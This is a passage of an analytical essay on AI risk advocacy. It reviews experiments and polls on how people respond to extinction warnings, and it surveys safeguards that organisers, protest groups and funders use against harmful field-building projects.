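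Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary readers in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

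Participants in the three main groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

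The table gives the average effect of reading the existential risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
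| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Most of the figures in the last three rows are positive, whereas we would expect negative figures if extinction stories distracted readers from immediate harms. People in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check their earlier results, and it did not reproduce the fall. Averaging the two studies with equal weight gives a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. A small effect remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

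The experiments are good evidence about what readers think, but they don't test the whole complaint. A participant can rate every risk highly, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff, so an editor who runs a story on extinction may drop one about biased hiring software. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

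The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require comparing what newspapers, funders and legislatures did before and after extinction became a prominent subject.

Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment then caused more worry about extinction. If so, investment and worry about extinction would rise together even if warnings had no effect on spending.

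### Which warnings people respond to

Campaigners also want to know which dangers to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

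Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24 they came fourth, which doesn't match the paper's summary that they did worst in every demographic.

The test ranked messages against one another, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have persuaded people. It had no control group and didn't measure anyone's opinions before and after. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down the theme's average. The low average for mental health came largely from a message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore".

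The top ranking of jobs may not matter much for campaigns either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to think that they should retrain, rather than that politicians should act.

In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a larger British trial, which measured willingness to act among 3,467 adults randomly assigned to read about different harms. On the trial's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction also came last in the American test, but job losses did much worse in Britain. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

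Fear and willingness to act may also have different causes. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. In its Manifund request for money to run its experiments, the group acknowledged that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

More general evidence also supports distinguishing attitudes from behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of subjects. The chatbots changed attitudes and got people to sign petitions and give to charity, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. If warnings about AI work the same way, a campaign that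 chooses the message that raises the most concern could end up with one that does little to produce signatures.

Small studies can easily exaggerate how persuadable people are. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people each read one of four short texts, and 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. No one read a text on another topic for comparison, and the form had three options for "more concerned" but only one for "less". A story about gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences between the texts were small enough to be due to chance.

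One of Wilson's texts stressed that experts were worried, but researchers otherwise seem to have paid little attention to who delivers a warning. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test in which a scientist, a pastor, a union leader and an AI executive give the same warning about extinction. Such a test would help groups choose a spokesperson, and it would be fairly cheap to add to a survey that already compares messages.

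### Backlash and lasting change

If warnings caused a backlash, people would become less concerned after hearing one. In Wilson's pilot, 2% said they had become less concerned. At Harvard, six of 89 people lowered their estimates, and none of the six were newcomers. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised perceptions of existential danger on average. None of these results suggests that many people react against a warning as soon as they hear it.

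An average can still hide opposite reactions. If a message raises concern by one point among Democrats and lowers it by half a point among Republicans, the average goes up while the parties move apart. Detecting a difference between the reactions of two equal-sized groups takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Few published results are broken down by party. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The newsletter Ben's Bites reports second-hand that older tests by campaign groups found "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. These results suggest that a group could choose different words for different audiences, but they don't show whether either phrase made the other party more hostile.

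We have even less evidence about how opinions change after the first day, because researchers usually survey people straight after they have read or heard the message. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) follows this pattern, with a survey before and after a packet of reading. The researchers included one packet, "Doomsday", with articles on severe risks to society, to check that a single reading session could detectably change views.

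Longer exposure doesn't guarantee a larger effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which chatbots covertly tried to influence their users. The paper argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because they pay people to sit through an openly persuasive conversation that few would choose to have. The experiment wasn't about AI risk, but the argument also applies to outreach. A paid participant reads the whole warning, whereas someone on a phone can scroll past it, so outreach probably affects opinion less outside experiments than inside them, for better or worse.

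### Where extinction ranks among public worries

Poll results on how much people fear extinction from AI vary widely with the question asked. Wilson quotes a 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In a YouGov poll, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. But when people had to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. And 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

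The 70% of voters who accepted the "global priority" statement is consistent with the 4%, because people can agree that a danger deserves priority without giving anything up. Many of those voters would presumably have said the same about several other dangers.

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 polling covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When the pollsters asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about human relationships and 57% about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include Seismic staff, say that in various polls around 60% also express concern about losing control of AI. Many people can therefore worry about losing control of AI even though extinction ranks low when they have to choose between worries.

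They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This suggests that a death parents could imagine in their own family did more to interest people in regulation than expert warnings did. Search data can't show how many people read about the warnings without looking anything up.

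Newer polls show growing unease about AI, though not specifically about extinction. King's College London reports that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. The later poll had 2,055 respondents. If the earlier one was about as large, chance could produce a difference of up to three points, so the rise is probably real but small. In another King's College London survey, from May 2026, 48% would rather avoid AI and 41% were afraid of it.

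Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. How important people consider the issue is more useful for campaigners to measure than how many people are worried, because a politician can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't affect anyone's vote.

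None of these trends can be attributed to outreach, because over the same years people also began using chatbots at work, read about layoffs and saw data centres going up nearby. A group that buys advertising could learn more by choosing half of its target towns at random, advertising only in those, and polling residents of all the towns some months later.

### Is opinion dividing by party?

In the United States, support for AI rules was too broad in late 2025 for the two parties' supporters to have taken opposite sides. Gallup found in October that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. If a party's supporters made up 45% of adults and included everyone who didn't want the rules, 56% of them would still want the rules. The parties could still disagree about a particular law, and a single poll doesn't show whether the gap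 between their supporters is growing.

*UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults in Britain plus some additional samples, found that people of most backgrounds wanted protection from AI, and that these views increasingly affected how they voted. According to *UK AI Compass*, a summary of the same research, the voters leaving Labour are the ones most worried about AI. Those who have given up on the political system tend to go to Reform, on the right, and those who think it can still be fixed to the Greens, on the left.

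People on different sides of British politics worry about AI, but the issue is becoming part of party politics. The survey can't show that AI made anyone switch parties, because people who distrust the government may distrust AI companies for the same reasons.

### Harms that surveys and experiments miss

Public surveys can test for distraction, immediate backlash and division by party, because these should appear in many people's answers. They are unlikely to detect an effect on rare violence. If all 10,800 of Hoes and Gilardi's participants had seen a frightening message that pushed one person in a million towards an attack, there would have been only about a 1% chance that it pushed any of them. A video with the same effect and 10 million viewers would push about ten people towards an attack.

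Officials' trust is also hard to study with experiments and polls. Officials judge a group by its past advice and by who vouches for it, and a national poll won't show that an official has stopped returning the group's calls. ControlAI could randomise the order in which it approaches members of parliament, then compare public statements by members it has met with statements by members it hasn't yet approached. This would show whether meetings change what politicians say, but not whether a clumsy meeting made them less willing to see the next group.

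Experiments are least useful for learning why people founded AI companies. There are only a few such founders, they made their decisions years ago, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 2015 without Bostrom's book. Researchers could test for a more common version of the same effect, in which warnings about powerful AI make some machine learning students keener to build it. They could give students different accounts of AI risk and later record where they apply for jobs. Hoes and Gilardi, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares asked people how worried they were, not where they wanted to work.

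## Proposed safeguards and what they cost

Organisers and funders use checks at every stage of a project, from planning to closure, to try to prevent the harms that surveys and experiments miss. Nobody seems to have compared projects that used a check with similar projects that didn't, so most of the evidence comes from single cases and organisers' judgement.

### Advice before launch

The easiest check is to ask people who might object. 80,000 Hours advises founders of risky projects to describe their plans to informed people in the field, and to drop the project if a significant minority still expects serious harm. Founders should give much less weight to the opinion that a project is merely useless, since every new idea leaves some people unimpressed.

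This distinction keeps founders from dropping many good projects. Suppose ten reviewers make independent errors of the same size as in the earlier voting model, and the founder drops a project if at least three of them put its value below −1. The founder would then drop 95% of projects worth −1 and only about 0.1% of projects worth +1. If the threshold were zero instead, the founder would also drop 20% of projects worth +1. However, reviewers who know one another share some errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the first rule stops only 73% of projects worth −1.

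In *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, Slattery (2023) suggested that funders could expect projects to have expert advisers, who would check what communicators and recruiters planned to tell people. A commenter, Yonatan Cale, asked how anyone would pick the experts, since some might be making the danger worse themselves and would tell a recruiter that they mainly needed more staff. Slattery's provisional answer was to use people who had published a paper on AI safety, received funding for such work or worked at a relevant organisation. That definition could include many employees of AI companies, so it doesn't remove Cale's worry.

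80,000 Hours also recommends working in an area for one to three years before leading a risky project there. It makes exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people couldn't spend a year training before they helped. Someone who expects very powerful AI soon would consider it a similar emergency, and three years of working in the area first might leave them no time for the project.

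### The plan for AI Safety Brussels

ENAIS and members of a Belgian effective altruism group followed much of this advice when they planned AI Safety Brussels. Brussels is a centre of European AI policy but had no established AI safety group with paid staff. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gergő, then a co-director of ENAIS, proposed student groups, social events and courses for hundreds of professionals a year. Gergő warned that the risks were "significantly higher" than for other local groups because of the city's importance to AI policy.

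The team decided not to seek meetings with officials, because existing think tanks were better placed to do that. It named its supporters, including an AI policy researcher who had lived in Belgium for 31 years. ENAIS's board oversaw the work. Gergő invited people to look for flaws in the strategy, and asked anyone who thought the group would do net harm to email him or object anonymously. An anonymous form takes almost no effort to set up, and it protects critics who depend on the same few funders as the people they criticise.

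These checks had weaknesses. Gergő asked for objections before the founding team had settled the strategy, so critics could judge only the general idea. He didn't list the particular risks or say how much opposition would stop the plan. All three board members helped run organisations in the same community and may have shared the team's enthusiasm. A retired EU official with no ties to the field would have been a more independent check.

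Gergő also addressed duplicated work. He listed six organisations that already tried to reach professionals, and argued that this work would still be neglected if all six doubled their capacity. He gave no figures, but naming similar groups at least lets them disagree.

### Risk assessments and small trials

Founders can make criticism easier by writing down how their project might do harm, how they would notice and what would make them stop. This should take a few days at most. Publishing a list of weak points could help opponents, so founders of sensitive projects may prefer to show theirs only to a few reviewers.

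A small trial limits the damage if the reviewers are wrong. 80,000 Hours thinks a few university events need little vetting, whereas a campaign for a major change in government policy needs a lot. Trials work best for problems that appear quickly. A pilot course in Brussels could reveal that the teaching was dull. But if 5% of professionals would come away hostile to the whole subject, a class of 15 would have a 46% chance of including none of them, and anyone who did feel that way might be too polite to say so.

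### Selecting recruits for concern about risk

MATS tries to avoid training people for capabilities work by choosing applicants who want to reduce catastrophic risk. In 2023 it advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety forums, job boards and Slack workspaces. Applicants had to answer difficult questions about AI safety and know the material from an introductory course. MATS also paid much less than most participants could have earned at an industry internship, which made the programme less attractive to people who mainly wanted money.

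One commenter thought these barriers did more harm than good, because anyone who wanted money or status already knew to go into AI. MATS replied that it offered fairly easy access to mentors at leading AI companies, which might attract ambitious people with little interest in safety. MATS has eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities work. Selection may partly explain that ratio, but nobody knows what the ratio would have been without selection.

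Concern about AI also doesn't reliably predict what someone will do about it. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei both worried about the dangers before they helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, so both would probably have passed this part of the selection.

Low pay excludes some people with children or debts, and advertising only within the field excludes people who have never heard of it. MATS began advertising more widely in summer 2023, on Twitter and through a popular YouTube channel. It expected the average quality of applicants to fall somewhat, but at first it did not receive a large number of applicants from these sources.

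*AI safety undervalues founders* proposes wide outreach with strict selection later. It argues that this would find more good candidates than MATS's early methods, and that if a campaign attracts many weak candidates, grantmakers and advanced programmes such as MATS can turn them away. But strict selection controls only who enters the AI safety field. A rejected student who has become enthusiastic about AI may still go to work for a company that builds it.

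### Choosing where programmes lead

Habryka judges a programme by whether it leads people towards building powerful AI or towards helping others understand it. Selecting people for their concern about AI would admit a worried engineer who then joins an AI company, an outcome that fails Habryka's test. Habryka calls the test only his best short summary, and says he would be happy to register predictions about whole classes of projects. If he published them, others could check them in a few years.

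Applying Habryka's test would mean losing some of the safety research inside AI companies. Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* includes Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, among its examples of successful careers. If programmes stopped sending people to such teams, the companies might fill the posts with people who worry less about the risks. No large programme seems to have adopted the test as a rule.

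### Rules against violence

Protest groups rely mainly on pledges and expulsions to prevent violence. PauseAI protesters promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression. PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* gives a practical reason, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI US also requires volunteers to sign an agreement to follow the law, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

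PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans threats and sets out penalties ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. PauseAI promises an independent way to complain about its senior leaders, but the code lists the outside contact as "to be confirmed".

According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. This kept PauseAI's position clear, but the two men then founded Stop AI, which had looser rules. Stop AI itself removed both men in 2025. The expulsion from PauseAI also didn't prevent confusion between the groups. After the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, both groups had to answer questions about a suspect who belonged to neither.

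Elmore says her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages. That kind of vetting can't catch someone who only chats on a public server, as the suspect did. PauseAI keeps its meetings and server open because it depends on volunteers and wants newcomers to feel welcome. Closing the server would lose it some of those newcomers and might drive angry people to places with no moderators. A ban on violent talk has a similar drawback, since people who learn to keep quiet give moderators no warning.

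Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, thinks such rules miss the main problem. She told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing peaceful groups with violent ones. He pointed out that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns. If he is right, silencing peaceful campaigners whose message frightens people could make violence more likely.

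### Dismissing a spokesperson

The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman to distance itself from his remark about burning down labs. Nobody has measured whether this reassured officials or discouraged anyone from violence. In *dirk's quick takes*, dirk called the decision a surrender to a pressure campaign and said it made the campaigners look as if they had a point. Another forum user replied that public speakers have to consider the most troubled people in their audience as well as the typical listener. A third thought people should say things like Sherman's remark, but perhaps from an organisation that didn't need political allies.

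Employees who see a colleague lose his job over podcast clips may avoid honest statements that sound alarming. The Center for AI Safety could have avoided much of this harm by checking Sherman's podcast more carefully before hiring him. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, presented him as someone who would make AI risk a "kitchen-table conversation", so his public remarks were clearly relevant to the job.

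### Open funding and separate organisations

Groups can answer accusations of astroturfing by disclosing their donors. The Future of Life Institute publishes its budget, for example, and Goldman identifies the institute as PauseAI's largest funder. But disclosure also helps opponents. Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration watch the field's funding and readily dismiss advice they can link to its major donors. Secrecy would probably do more harm, because Leicht expects any funded attempt to build a movement to become public anyway.

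Leicht would prefer fewer links between groups in the first place. Besides supporting narrow organisations for people such as artists or workers, he wants funders to clearly distance themselves from attempts to build a mass movement. He thinks career programmes should stay out of these attempts, and policy groups shouldn't try to benefit from protests or new books.

His best evidence is that supporters of the 2025 ban on state AI laws couldn't dismiss its opponents as a manufactured movement. He thinks this was because PauseAI's part was so small compared with Steve Bannon's. The message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction, also give some support to the case for groups with narrower concerns.

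Separation and disclosure can conflict. If a youth group and a protest group disclose that they have the same main donor, the public learns that they are connected. They would need different donors to be truly separate, which is difficult in a field with one dominant funder. Separate groups may also know less about one another's plans and duplicate more work. If every new group chooses a narrow subject, fewer people will warn the public about extinction.

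### Refusals by funders

A funder can stop a harmful project whose founders ignore advice, if they can't get the money elsewhere. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund screens out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm. The fund's *Our grantmaking process* names two particular worries: work that speeds up AI progress, and "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe and encourages complacency.

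One fund manager assesses each application in writing and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. This gives strong objections extra weight. If four managers give a project +4 and a fifth gives it 0 for being useless, the average is 3.2 and it passes. If the fifth expects serious harm and gives it −5, the average is 2.2 and it fails. In a panel of ten, however, nine scores of +4 and one of −5 would average 3.1, and the project would pass.

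It is hard to tell how much harm such reviews prevent, because funders publish little about the projects they refuse. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. The fund fictionalised the examples to keep applicants anonymous, and wrote them mainly to help donors decide whether to give. Asya Bergal, a former chair of the fund, has also listed common reasons for rejection, including that several people had reported bad experiences with an applicant who wanted money for movement-building.

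Private reports can reveal problems missing from an application, but applicants can't answer complaints they never hear about. No major funder in the field seems to have published a case of ending a grant because the project was doing harm.

### When a few funders decide

A mistaken refusal does more harm when there are few other places to apply. Leicht writes in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that very few funders and recruitment channels built the field's policy organisations. Even separate funds can share judges. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) listed Bergal as its chair while she also worked at Open Philanthropy, so she might have assessed someone at one after turning them down at the other.

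If a single cautious funder had made the decision, Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety might not have been funded. The ARM Fund's team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to pay for them, while other funders were sceptical of public communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The videos have since reached hundreds of thousands of new people, and the team considers the grant one of its best. The team is judging its own grant, but the size of the audience alone suggests that the other funders were too cautious.

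The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, partly because of concerns about legal and reputational risk. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers explains that some of the most exciting grants caused legal or reputational problems for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. These included grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy. The manager thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, but had begun to limit which projects to consider because of it and no longer wanted to work that way.

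In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen and Habryka discuss the same problem at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Habryka considers "risk averse and opinionated". He has since started Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. The first round should distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the donors.

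Like adding more funders, this gives both unusual ideas and harmful ones more chances of being funded. The evaluators aren't fully independent either. A commenter expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, because the field is small. Lightcone Commons could reduce the risk of funding harmful projects by letting any evaluator mark a project as harmful and requiring the others to read the objection before they decide.

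### Evaluations, closures and records of failure

Published evaluations can show donors when a project is failing. In a report on its winter 2023–24 programme, for example, MATS explained how it selects mentors, so outsiders can criticise the method as well as the results.

Evaluations are less useful if nobody checks them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten research papers and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small, so the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%. Navaie proposes a scoring system for research claims that funders and journals could use, but warns that those who adopt it when others don't may be at a disadvantage.

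Training programmes face the same problem. A programme that reports how many of its alumni build more powerful AI may lose donors to one that doesn't count them. Funders could solve this by requiring the same figures from every programme.

Measuring the wrong thing can also do harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of British hospitals that faced penalties if patients waited more than four hours. Some asked ambulances to drive more slowly so that the wait would start later. Cale thinks field-builders could make a similar mistake if they judge their work by how many people join, because they would count every recruit as a success, whatever the recruit goes on to do.

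When a project seems to do more harm than good, the most direct remedy is to close it, as Habryka and Pace did with the Lightcone Offices. Founders of doubtful projects may carry on because they fear they won't find other work. A commenter on Bergal's essay suggested that funders promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to people who try field-building, fail, and can't find a decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, and the commenter expected most people to need only a few months' support. The proposal was meant to encourage people to start projects, but it would also make closing them easier.

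Records of failure help other founders avoid the same mistakes. 80,000 Hours admits that it hired too quickly in its early years and put effort into marketing before it had a service that suited its users. An organisation that has since succeeded risks little by admitting this, but the founder of a failed project may soon need a job or another grant and so has less reason to be open. Funders could hold back a small final payment until the founder writes a page about what went wrong.

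### Has caution cost the field public support?

Some campaigners think the field has for years been too careful. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* objects that almost no major organisation worked on activism or coalition-building, although 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. Transformer suggests that the attack on Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

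The most concrete evidence comes from Britain. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour recalls experts warning his group about "downside risks" and telling it that politicians weren't ready to hear about superintelligence, extinction or binding regulation. The group briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign. The experts were wrong that politicians wouldn't listen. They may still have been right about some harms that these figures don't show, because a lawmaker who found the briefing absurd would probably just decline the next one.

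Another complaint is that too many qualifications weaken a message. One commenter thinks the field wasted the attention that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracted, because people in AI safety kept adding scenarios and exceptions until the public lost interest. Yet public unease about AI kept growing. Caution has probably reduced organised support for the field more than public agreement with it. When *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* appeared, only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after the book.

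Those who recommend caution have worried about this too. Dalton and Vollmer told their audience not to reduce their advice to "don't do projects", and said the advice applied equally to established and new organisations.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* is by a maths teacher who helped found PauseAI Australia and began contacting politicians in early 2025. The teacher admits that 50 people with political connections would do much better, but says they weren't doing it. Whether an amateur should wait depends on how likely an expert is to come. Suppose the teacher's meeting with a politician is worth 1, an expert's later meeting would be worth 10, and the first meeting has a 20% chance of spoiling the second. If there is a 10% chance that an expert will come, the expected loss is 0.2, which is less than the teacher's meeting is worth, so the teacher should go ahead.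 At 90%, the expected loss rises to 1.8, and the teacher should leave the meeting to the expert.

Brussels, with its several think tanks, is closer to the second case, so Gergő was probably right to keep the new group away from officials. In a country with no AI policy groups, the same restraint could mean that nobody warns its politicians.
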